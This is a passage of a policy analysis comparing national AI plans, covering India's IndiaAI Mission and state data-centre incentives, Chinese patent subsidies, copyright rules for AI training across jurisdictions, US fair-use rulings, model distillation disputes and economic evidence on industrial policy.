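Slow spending alone does not explain the delay. India's chip-manufacturing programme spent only 638 crore rupees of a budgeted 6,903 crore in 2024–25, but the cabinet still approved a second phase worth 127,000 crore in July 2026, as The Pioneer's *Govt bets big on mobiles, chips with Rs 1.9 lakh crore* (2026) reports. That amount is 12 times the AI mission's entire budget.

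On the four continuity questions, the mission is still in force, has in practice replaced the 2018 strategy, and is still run by the same body. Most of the promised money has not arrived. Some of the work is finished, including several models, but a planned government-owned cluster of 3,000 chips is not, and the ministry had only recently ordered a large AI computer for a data centre in Delhi. Narendra Modi has been prime minister since 2014, so the national programme has never faced a change of governing party, although some Indian states have.

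### Andhra Pradesh and Telangana

Indian states control land, collect part of the sales tax and own most of the companies that distribute electricity, so they can offer a data-centre company more than the IndiaAI Mission can. When Andhra Pradesh and Telangana split in 2014, Telangana kept Hyderabad and its large technology industry, so Andhra Pradesh had to attract companies to smaller cities.

In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI data-centre hub at Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh. Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of the rival state of Karnataka, said Andhra Pradesh's incentives were worth 22,000 crore rupees and listed discounts on land and water, free electricity transmission and refunds of state sales tax. His figure is about a quarter of the project's value, which Andhra Pradesh put at 87,520 crore, and more than twice the national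 AI mission's five-year budget.

The two sums are not quite comparable, because much of the Andhra package is forgone tax. Its real cost, like that of American states' exemptions, depends on whether the company would have come for less. The national government has strengthened the companies' position by offering foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Companies can claim it in any state, so it gives no state an advantage.

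Changes of government have disrupted projects in Andhra Pradesh. In January 2019 Chandrababu Naidu's government agreed a ₹70,000 crore plan for data-centre parks with the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate. Naidu lost power that spring. The next government approved a smaller Adani project of about ₹14,600 crore in 2020, and its chief minister laid the foundation stone only in 2023. Naidu returned to office in 2024, and Adani is now one of Google's partners in Visakhapatnam. Both governments wanted data centres and worked with Adani, but the change of government still led to a new agreement and a delay of several years.

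Telangana's change of government was smoother. The state adopted a data-centre policy in 2016, and in 2020 Amazon's cloud business announced plans to invest about 20,800 crore rupees there. The Congress party took over in December 2023 and kept courting the company, which in January 2025 announced plans to invest another 60,000 crore. Amazon already had data centres around Hyderabad by then, which probably made the policy easier to continue. By contrast, Adani's project in Andhra Pradesh was still an agreement on paper in 2019, so the new government there could renegotiate it without losing much.

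## Intellectual property rules in national AI plans

Intellectual property rules appeal to governments because others, such as authors, publishers or rival companies, bear most of the cost. India's government has struggled to spend its AI budget, but one new law could give developers access to almost everything published in the country.

### China's patent subsidies

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention, usually for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Around 1999, Chinese cities and provinces began paying people to apply for patents. They refunded official fees or paid a bonus for each granted patent, and universities added awards. The central government also set targets, and its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to raise the number of "high-value" invention patents from 6.3 to 12 per 10,000 people.

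The tax system adds a larger incentive. Patents count towards the certification that cuts a company's profit tax from 25% to 15%. A company with a taxable profit of 100 million yuan saves 10 million a year, far more than it costs to file or buy a few weak patents. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies*, found that this programme, which economists call InnoCom, lowered the value of patents, either because the new patents were worse or because companies traded existing ones inefficiently.

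Findings on other patent incentives are mixed. The economists Long and Wang used provincial data from 1985 to 2010 and found that average patent quality fell while the number of patents rose. Subsidies and tax preferences could explain both changes. *Could government lead the way*, which uses provincial data from 1995 to 2010, finds that subsidies raised both quality and quantity, though their influence faded over time. Chen and Zhang (2018) studied applications by companies and found that research spending was associated with more patents of every type, but subsidies only with more design patents, which protect a product's appearance.

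Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. Suppose a province produces 200 patents a year, 100 of them good, and a subsidy raises this to 400, of which 120 are good. The province has paid for 20 more good patents and 180 more weak ones, and the share of good patents has fallen from 50% to 30%. None of these studies is specifically about AI.

By 2020 China's central government wanted fewer and better patents. In February of that year it told universities to stop rewarding applications, according to China IPR (2021). The patent office, CNIPA, extended the policy to all applicants in January 2021 with its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration*, which called for an end to every application subsidy. China IP Law Update reports that filing subsidies had to stop by the end of June 2021, but local governments could cover up to half of the official fees for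 granted patents until 2025. CNIPA later told them to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

At least one city, Sanya, was still introducing patent subsidies in November 2021, when it announced payments of up to 5,000 yuan for each domestic invention patent, according to National Law Review's *China's Sanya City Issues New Patent Subsidy Measures* (2021). Official fees up to the grant of a patent were about 3,500 yuan, so half of them would have been about 1,750 yuan. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2022) lists the subsidies as ending on 1 January 2026, but that date comes from the announcement and doesn't show that every city complied. The tax break for certified companies continues.

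Governments can also examine AI patent applications sooner. Chinese rules from 2017 let applicants in favoured fields, including new information technology, request priority. The patent office then aims to give a first response within 45 days and a decision within a year. In 2019, Singapore started a scheme that could grant an AI patent in six months. Faster examination is useful where products quickly become outdated, but it puts AI applicants ahead of others in the queue.

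Patent counts are a poor measure of an AI plan's success. China accounted for about 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, by Stanford HAI's count, yet its best models still trail the American ones. Counting patents gives a small change to a camera the same weight as a new way of training models, and it leaves out methods that companies keep secret or publish instead of patenting. Many patents go unused. Chinese officials have reviewed 1.349 million patents at more than 2,700 universities and institutes to find those with practical value, according to XJTLU, a university in Suzhou.

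### Copying a million news articles

A company that trains a model on a million news articles must first copy them, and copyright law generally forbids copying without the owner's permission. The table shows how six places would treat the same commercial company.

| | Can it copy the articles? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, unless this would unreasonably harm the owners | Mostly publishers |
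| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access to them | Mostly publishers, apart from any subscription fees |
| European Union | Yes, with lawful access, except where the owner has opted out | Publishers, unless they opt out |
| United States | Depends on the facts; courts are still deciding | Unsettled |
| Britain | Only with a licence | The developer |
| India (proposal) | Yes, with lawful access and a compulsory payment | The developer, at a rate set by officials |

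Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act took effect in January 2019. It lets people copy a work for purposes other than enjoying the ideas or feelings expressed in it, and names data analysis as an example. A company could normally copy a million newspaper articles for data analysis, even for profit, without asking or paying. The main exception is copying that unreasonably harms the copyright owner. If a newspaper already sold its archive as a database for analysis, the company would probably have to buy it.

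Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act contains an exception for "computational data analysis", which also covers commercial use. A company must have lawful access to the material, so it cannot bypass a paywall. But if it has a subscription, the publisher cannot use the contract to forbid the analysis. Publishers in Singapore therefore have less control than those in Europe, who can refuse to allow it.

The European Union adopted two copyright exceptions in 2019. Universities and other research organisations can copy works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Everyone else can copy works unless the owner has opted out by reserving the rights, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable form. If a company wants to train a model on a million articles and publishers have opted out for 700,000 of them, it may copy the other 300,000 but must license or leave out the 700,000.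 The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Opting out is of little use to publishers who did not know they could do so when a developer copied their archive, because removing an article from a trained model is very difficult.

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training on all lawfully accessed works. Copyright owners could not refuse, but they would keep the right to payment. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they earned money from a model, and a central body would distribute it. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a developer earning 10 billion rupees would pay 100 million rupees, so each work would earn one rupee if the body divided the money equally among 100 million works. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, objected and wanted a copyright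 exception with an opt-out for owners instead. Parliament does not appear to have enacted the proposal.

Permission to train on an article does not generally include permission to reprint it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court held that the European exception did not cover this. Three Japanese newspapers sued the AI search company Perplexity that year over its use of their articles, despite Japan's broad exception.

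### American fair use after ROSS

The United States has no copyright exception specifically for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that judges apply case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

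In September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided the first appeal on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, with questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use.

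ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from public judgments. The court looked at the product's purpose instead. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find the law, and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same job. ROSS could have written its questions from the judgments themselves, and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but that made no difference.

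The ruling does not settle the case of the million articles. The judges called ROSS's case "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that its system did not generate text. But under their method, the company's plans would matter. It has a good argument that a translation tool wouldn't compete with newspapers, whereas a plan to sell daily news summaries makes it look more like ROSS.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that two California judges found training on books to be fair use in June 2025, and that both rulings depended on the facts. One judge treated Anthropic's storage of pirated books separately from its training, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. In the other case, against Meta, the writers who sued lost largely because they had not shown harm to their market. Neither ruling protects companies that obtain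 works unlawfully, according to JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026).

The most relevant case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, where news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind his court. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), both sides asked Stein in September to decide without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Sag says in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

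American courts can normally award at least $750 for each infringed work, so infringing a million articles could cost $750 million if their publishers had registered them in time and the court counted them separately. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers in the New York case assert rights in 10.8 million works, which would come to $8.1 billion at the same rate.

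The Trump administration has taken OpenAI's side. In a September filing, the Department of Justice (2026) linked the case to the national policy of AI dominance. It also argued that compulsory payment would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, as Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. The filing surprised other key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*, so it was hardly a carefully coordinated part of the national AI plan. Judge Stein does not have to accept the department's position, and a later administration could argue the opposite.

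### Britain's stalled exception

Since 2014, section 29A of Britain's copyright act has let people copy works for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Conservative ministers proposed extending it to companies in 2022 and dropped the idea the next year after musicians and publishers protested. Labour revived the proposal in December 2024, with an opt-out for copyright owners. Its consultation drew 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

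In its March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government abandoned its preference for the opt-out and did not choose a replacement. Lawyers disagree about how much the government ruled out. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) treats a broad exception without an opt-out as ruled out, while Osborne Clarke (2026) considers every option still open. The House of Lords had just recommended a licensing-based system and opposed a commercial exception, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. For now, the company would need a licence if it copied the million articles in Britain.

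### Licences and investment

Developers argue that a model learns patterns from articles and does not republish them. Sag (2026), an American law professor, adds in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing on the scale of the internet is impossible. Rights holders answer that AI products compete with the works used to train them. They also say that a market for training licences already exists and that unpaid copying harms it, as the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in the New York case.

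Both sides are partly right about licensing, because its practicality depends on the material. A company could plausibly license a million articles from a few dozen large publishers, and OpenAI has signed such deals, including one with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. But a company could not negotiate with the people who wrote billions of web pages, many of whom nobody can identify. Requiring individual licences for everything would therefore favour the richest developers and the largest publishers. India's approach avoids these negotiations, but officials would have to guess a fair price.

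There is little evidence that copyright rules change where AI companies invest. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* calls the effect of Britain's current law on the economy "uncertain". *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where academics needed copyright owners' consent. That study covers universities, but a company deciding where to put a data centre also has to consider electricity, chips and capital.

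A developer can move its training abroad more easily than it can move the whole company. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an infringing copy. If that view stands, a developer can keep its researchers in London, train in a country with looser rules and sell the model to British customers. Britain's strict law would then push some data-centre work abroad without earning British publishers much.

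The countries with the clearest copyright exceptions do not lead in AI. American developers built the strongest models while their legal position was uncertain, and Japanese developers are not among the leaders despite Japan's broad exception. These comparisons can't rule out a smaller effect, especially for start-ups that could not survive a lawsuit.

### Who owns publicly funded results

If the state pays for research, it can keep the results, give them away or let the researchers own them. The United States chose private ownership in the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and small companies keep patents on federally funded inventions. The government gets a free licence for its own use. It can also require the owner to license the invention to others, for instance if nobody is putting it to use, but no agency used this power in the act's first 45 years.

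Other countries have since adopted similar rules. Participants in the EU's Horizon Europe programme generally own what they produce, as do developers of models under the IndiaAI Mission. China usually lets the institution that did the work own the patent, and a 2015 law guarantees the researchers at least half of the proceeds from a sale or licence unless they have agreed other terms with the institution. Private ownership gives someone a reason to turn a discovery into a product, but taxpayers may pay for the research and then pay again for the product. Japan's ICOT instead gave its software away in 1992, but free access did not create customers for it.

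### Why China promotes open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, or parameters, so that others can download, run and adapt it. The AI Plus opinions of 2025 support open-source communities and encourage universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Open models suit a government that wants AI in every factory and hospital, because users don't need a foreign supplier's permission or a large budget.

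Releasing models openly also suits a country short of chips. A company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own computers, so it doesn't use up Chinese computing capacity. Foreign engineers find faults in the model and build tools around it, which makes the next Chinese model easier to adopt. But the developer gives up some income and control, so Chinese companies don't open everything. Alibaba, for example, has kept some of its most powerful models closed.

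### Trade secrets and distillation

A developer that keeps its model weights private relies mainly on trade secret law. This law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner does not have to register the information, and the protection lasts as long as it stays secret. American prosecutors used this law against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. But trade secret law does not stop a rival from discovering the same information independently or by studying a product it obtained lawfully.

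That limit matters for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might send a million programming problems to a rival's model, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar answers. The company gets some of the benefit of the rival's research at a fraction of the cost, without ever seeing the rival's weights.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed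 the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, an account that fits better with the research and price competition in China.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country that uses false names. Copyright is also a weak basis for a claim, because American law protects only works with a human author. The strongest legal claim is probably over the use of fake accounts, rather than the training on outputs.

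Publishers can fairly ask why a developer should be free to train on their articles without permission, yet object when a rival trains on its model's answers. Developers can reasonably reply that the rival agreed to their terms and is building a direct substitute. But the point about substitutes is close to Thomson Reuters' argument against the AI company ROSS.

### Have statutes lasted longer than spending promises?

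The copyright exceptions have been more stable than most of the budgets. Japan's has stayed in force through several changes of prime minister, and Britain's narrow exception for research has been in force under seven prime ministers. British ministers promised a supercomputer, cancelled it and promised it again over a much shorter period. An exception doesn't need new money every year and is hard to repeal once companies rely on it.

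Comparing laws that passed with spending that ministers only announced makes the laws look better than they should. Proposed rules also fail, as Britain's commercial exception has done twice. Even after passing the American CHIPS and Science Act, Congress gave the National Science Foundation far less than the act authorised. Laws seem to last best when they take effect without any further decision.

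A law's wording can stay nearly the same for decades while its application remains unpredictable. Congress wrote fair use into statute in 1976 and has barely changed the wording since, yet AI developers still don't know whether they may copy a million articles. China's patent subsidies, by contrast, lasted for more than 20 years without a national law requiring them, because local officials had targets to meet.

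## What the plans have in common and which parts lasted

Most of what governments promise for AI needs a budget, though a copyright exception does not. The promises take very different legal forms, and the table compares eight of them.

| Plan | Legal form | Who controls the money, and for how long | Local contribution | Main shock | Document in force? | Body still there? | Money arrived? | Work finished? |
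|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI plan (2017) | Cabinet document | Ministries, provinces and state funds; no total, goals to 2030 | Land, subsidies, investment funds | Property slump, chip export controls | Yes | Partly; new leadership since 2023 | No total to check | Not due until 2030 |
| US, CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Statute | Congress; chip money at once, science money yearly | State tax breaks | New president, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Chip money provided; 59% of the science foundation's limit for 2023–26 | Partly; Intel's Ohio factories are years late |
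| US, Genesis Mission (2025) | Executive order | Energy Department and other agencies, mostly yearly | Universities join project teams | Congress refused a $1.2 billion request | Yes | Yes | First awards only | Just begun |
| Canada, AI strategy (2017) | Agreements with a charity | Federal government; five years, then ten for research | Provinces help fund the institutes | New prime minister, same party | Yes | Yes | Research money slowly, computing money late | Chairs nearly; large computer no |
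| Britain, Edinburgh supercomputer (2023) | Announcement, later a budget | Treasury; nothing firm at first, now to 2030 | University spent £31 million on a building | New party and a budget gap, 2024 | Restored after ten months | Yes | Budgeted, mostly unspent | Due in early 2028 |
| South Korea, AI strategy (2019) | Cabinet decision | Government, yearly | Gwangju shared the cost of its data centre | Two changes of party, research cut | No, replaced | Yes | Cut in 2024, then restored | Graduate schools yes; computing centre no |
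| EU, Coordinated Plan (2018) | Agreement with member states | Mostly national governments; the Union's share for seven years | States and regions share the cost of computers | Late start to the 2021 research programme | Revised in 2021, with a newer plan beside it | Yes | Most of the Union's share; the overall total is uncheckable | Most supercomputers yes; gigafactories no |
| India, IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Cabinet decision | Finance ministry, yearly over five years | States offer their own incentives | Budget cuts after slow spending | Yes | Yes | Under 3% by the end of 2025 | Some models; public chip cluster no |

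The bodies responsible for the plans have lasted best. Funding and project completion have been weaker, often because tenders were late and spending was slow rather than because politicians cancelled plans.

The table is weak evidence of how elections affect AI plans, because only three of the eight plans have been through a change of governing party at national level: the American statute, the Edinburgh computer and South Korea's strategy. None of the eight is ten years old, and all are well-known plans from large economies. A strategy that a small country published in 2019 and then dropped would leave few records, so this selection probably makes AI plans look more durable than they are.

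### What protects a plan

Statutes have stayed in force longer than orders, though an order can last as long if nobody in power wants to cancel it. The American and South Korean AI statutes are still in force, while Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. But Biden kept Trump's 2019 order, and China's cabinet document has lasted nine years. Even a statute that stays in force protects funding only if it provides the money itself, as the CHIPS and Science Act did for chips but not for science.

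It is less clear that arm's-length bodies protect research. CIFAR's programme in Canada has been steady, but so have Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a ministry, and Germany's jointly funded AI centres. All three cost little compared with a supercomputer and have been promised funding for several years at a time. None of the eight plans includes an independent body that relied on yearly grants and then faced a hostile new government, so the effect of independence cannot be separated from these other advantages.

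Finished projects are more likely to last than planned ones, but starting construction may not be enough to protect a project. Britain's Labour government kept the AI chips its predecessor had already paid for, but cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer even though the university had built a wing for it. Working machines can also be lost. ARCHER2, Edinburgh's older supercomputer, was due to close last month with no replacement ready. Many of China's new data centres remained standing but had few customers.

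Local partners tend to defend a programme when their money goes into the same institution as the central government's, as with Germany's AI centres. Local governments with their own separate projects are more likely to copy one another, as Chinese provinces did with computing capacity. Both patterns have exceptions. The Scottish Government wanted the Edinburgh computer but could not save it, while Hefei backed its own memory chip maker and now has a very valuable stake in it.

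A plan's name can also mislead, because its funding can change while the name stays, and its work can continue after the name is gone. Canada's renewed strategy was much larger than the original but gave less per year to AI research through CIFAR. The United States turned a grant for Intel's factories into a purchase of Intel's shares under the same act. South Korea dropped the name of its New Deal but kept the graduate schools, and the best research from DARPA's Strategic Computing programme continued under a law about high-performance computing.

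### Public money and private investment

Nobody has a reliable worldwide total for public spending on AI. The most careful count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers only the United States and part of Europe. It estimates that the US federal government spent about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, with more than three quarters going to grants and most of the rest to ordinary contracts. Annual spending rose quickly, reaching nearly $5.9 billion in 2024.

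Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, which is 14 times the federal total for all twelve years and almost 50 times the federal figure for 2024. With a gap that large, it is hard to credit a public plan with the growth of a country's AI industry. But the gap is a poor measure of the value of the public money, which pays for different things. The health department and the National Science Foundation each supplied roughly 40% of federal AI grants by 2024, largely for research that few venture capitalists would fund. Because the science foundation's share is so large, a deep cut to its budget would affect much of public AI research, even if the White House protected programmes with "AI" in the title.

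For Europe, Stanford HAI counts $3.7 billion in contracts over the same period, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. These figures are not comparable with the American ones. The European total omits grants, because governments do not publish them in a consistent form, and overstates framework agreements by counting them at their maximum value. The American figure is better because it records sums that agencies formally committed. Neither figure includes tax relief or share purchases, and there is no figure for China, where both matter a great deal.

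A second dataset shows how much estimates of AI spending depend on the method. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, uses governments' stated AI budgets, mainly from an OECD database. It puts Britain's average before 2020 at almost $4.2 billion a year, more than twice the total Stanford HAI found in British contracts over twelve years. Britain's 2018 AI deal was worth less than £1 billion in total, including company money, so the higher figure probably includes much spending that wasn't specifically for AI. The same method puts the American average at under $1.7 billion a year, which would mean Britain outspent the United States.

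### Similar texts, different records

*How countries write their AI futures*, an article by Antoine and Chalmers for LSE Business Review, compares the latest strategies of 56 countries. It scores each text on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and groups countries with similar scores. The four resulting groups do not match the American, European and Chinese models into which commentators often sort countries. China is in a group with India, Japan and Estonia, and the United States is in one with Britain, Brazil, Bangladesh and Sweden. The largest group includes France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

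The wording of a strategy seems to be a poor guide to how long its funding will last. Germany and South Korea, both in that largest group, write about AI in similar terms, but Germany gave its AI centres permanent funding while South Korea cut its research budget sharply. A country's position also depends on which document is chosen to represent it. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and note that the White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 would have placed the country elsewhere.

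Faveri and Bhasin asked whether national strategies are becoming more alike. Almost all of the 74 strategies they coded support research and ethical AI, but only 23 make human rights a goal and only 15 include national security as one. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Governments agree on economic aims and general ethical language, but much less on commitments that might restrict what governments can do.

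They also compared national strategies with regional ones. African strategies follow the African Union's most closely, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists use it as a template. EU members share the Commission's economic and regulatory aims but put less weight on diversity and inclusion.

The method has weaknesses, some of which Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge. They left out 11 strategies that were not in English. Eighteen of the 74 strategies date from 2019, so one busy year can look like a trend in a count by year. The method also gives a single sentence on human rights the same weight as a chapter.

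*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026), a smaller comparison of 25 countries, found a sustained emphasis on research and computing but much less consistent support for demand, such as subsidies for buyers or rules on public purchasing. India has too few users for its subsidised chips, which suggests why support for demand matters.

### What economists have found about industrial policy

Economists have become more favourable to industrial policy in the past few years, partly because of better methods. The World Bank's research department now concedes that the bank's hostility of 30 years ago "has not aged well", according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How the World Bank's Rethink on Industrial Policy Could Affect Energy Sector*.

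Older studies usually compared industries and found that those with more subsidies did worse. Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to show why this comparison proves little. In their example, two industries would grow by 8% and 4% a year without help, the second more slowly because its markets work badly. A well-informed government subsidises the second industry three times as heavily. With plausible costs for the subsidies, growth rises to 8.2% in the first industry and 5.8% in the second. The subsidies helped both, but a researcher who sees only the results finds that the more heavily subsidised industry grew more slowly. A corrupt government that gave money to its friends could produce the same pattern.

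Recent studies therefore look for industries that received support for reasons unrelated to their prospects. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade protected some French regions from British cotton more than others. The better protected regions built up mechanised spinning and kept it after the blockade ended. In North America, protected shipyards moved from wood to metal ships, but there is little sign that they could compete abroad. South Korea promoted heavy industry in the 1970s because its leaders faced a military threat and believed they needed to make their own weapons. Juhász and colleagues conclude that such policies have typically moved resources in the intended direction, often with large long-term effects.

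This research cannot show whether governments choose well, because when a wartime accident decides who gets help, the study measures the effect of the help without the lobbying and bad judgement that can affect a government's choice. A policy can also succeed in expanding an industry that did not need expanding. Aiyar and Benatiya Andaloussi (2025), in *Industrial Policy Can Lift Productivity—but Comes With Risks and Trade-offs*, summarise recent IMF research and stress that the results depend on the industry. Gulf Today's *National industrial policies can be effective but they carry risks* (2025) reports the IMF's warning that such policies can raise prices and draw resources away from better uses.

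The historical cases apply only partly to AI. French spinners and Korean steelmakers were catching up with a technology that already worked elsewhere and changed slowly. A government that wants its factories to use existing AI models is in a similar position. But if it wants to build the world's best model, the standard it has to beat rises every few months, and there is no good historical study of that situation.

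Two studies look at AI directly. *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?* (Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou, 2025) covers regions of the EU and Britain between 2003 and 2021. Governments may give research money to regions that are already strong, so the study uses changes in national defence research, which depend largely on wars and threats. It combines these with each region's mix of industries before the period began to predict which regions would gain most. A 10% increase in public research spending led to 2.7% more AI patents per person. The method assumes that defence research affects AI patents only through public research spending, which is doubtful if defence ministries also buy AI. The result also concerns research money in general, not AI strategies.

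Liu and colleagues address more directly whether AI plans work. They followed inventors in 42 countries before and after each country's first national AI policy and compared them with inventors in countries that did not yet have one. After a policy, the share of unusually novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points. The number of AI patents grew in both groups, but inventors in countries with a policy filed about 9% fewer than they would have if they had kept pace with the comparison group. The researchers think these inventors had moved to riskier projects. Novel patents in their data were more likely to end up at either extreme, with no citations or among the most cited.

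Several tests support the result. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and patents outside AI changed much less. When countries were given random policy dates, only about 3% of the trials produced a comparable fall.

The most encouraging finding is that highly cited patents had recovered and moved ahead by the eighth year after a country's first AI policy. Because the data end in 2019, that result can include only countries whose first policy came by 2011, such as the United States, where the researchers count a robotics programme as the first AI policy. Canada's and China's 2017 plans contribute two years of data at most. The study provides good evidence that public programmes can change what inventors work on, but very little about the long-term effect of the current plans.

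### Should a plan build on existing strengths?

Many governments plan to develop a bit of everything: chips, data centres, models and rules. *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (Kerry and Mishra, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that this wastes money. It recommends that each country choose two or three industries it is already good at, use AI to improve them and then move into related ones. Bangladesh, for example, could use cameras and AI to check the quality of the clothes it makes, and later make more technical fabrics.

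In a dataset of private investment in AI companies from 2014 to 2025, Japanese investment went mainly to robotics and manufacturing, and Indian investment to finance and education. Earlier research by the same team also found that countries rarely move into industries unrelated to what they already do.

This shows what usually happens, not what a government should pay for. If investors already put money into Japanese robotics, a public programme may fund work that would have happened anyway. South Korea succeeded in heavy industry even though, as Juhász and colleagues note, nobody, including the World Bank, would finance the projects when its drive began. A planner who looked only at the country's strengths at the time would have advised against it. One success does not make such a bet wise for other countries, and the same economists warn against drawing general rules from East Asia.

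Security is another reason for a country to build what it is bad at. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes growing concern among middle-sized powers about the legal risk of relying on American cloud and AI companies. Improving a garment industry would not reduce that risk. Kerry and Mishra partly allow for this by accepting investment in chips or computing where a shortage holds back an industry. Their advice seems soundest for countries with small budgets, which could not build a competitive chip industry or a leading model anyway.

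### Separating a plan from the boom

AI has grown almost everywhere since 2017, with or without a good plan. A government can therefore point to more AI companies, patents and data centres after nearly any policy. Measuring the policy's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it.

China's AI pilot zones offer one way to estimate this. The science ministry named 18 of them in 2019 and 2020, according to *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*, which compares companies inside and outside the zones. A researcher could compare a pilot city with a similar city in the same province that was not chosen. Suppose both had 100 AI companies at the start, and four years later the pilot city has 250 and the other has 210. The pilot city gained 150 companies and the other gained 110 without a zone, so the zone's estimated effect is the difference, 40 companies. Economists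 call this method difference-in-differences, and Liu and colleagues applied a version of it to whole countries.

The method works only if the two cities would have grown at the same rate without the zone. The ministry probably chose promising cities, so the researcher should check that the two grew alike for several years before the zone began. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* deals with part of the problem by dropping every province that has no pilot city, so it no longer compares Shanghai with poor inland regions. It still finds that young people started more businesses in the pilot cities. However, the estimate more than triples when the study also controls for other differences between cities, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

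Companies that move between cities can also distort the comparison. If 20 of the pilot city's companies came from the other city, both would have had 230 without the moves. Relocation would then explain the whole gap of 40, and the country would have gained no companies. Researchers can check by tracing where companies were first registered, or by using comparison cities too far away to lose many companies to the zone.

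The effect may also vary by region. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, which studies a related set of pilot zones, finds a significant effect on innovation only in cities along the Yangtze, one of China's richer regions. A national average would not show this difference, and a government that copied the policy in a poor region might not get the same result.

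Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only what the zones added. Firms in both cities operate under the same national plan, pay the same national taxes and can hire graduates from the same universities, so the comparison leaves out any effect the plan had on the whole country. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare countries, which are far fewer and differ in many more ways.
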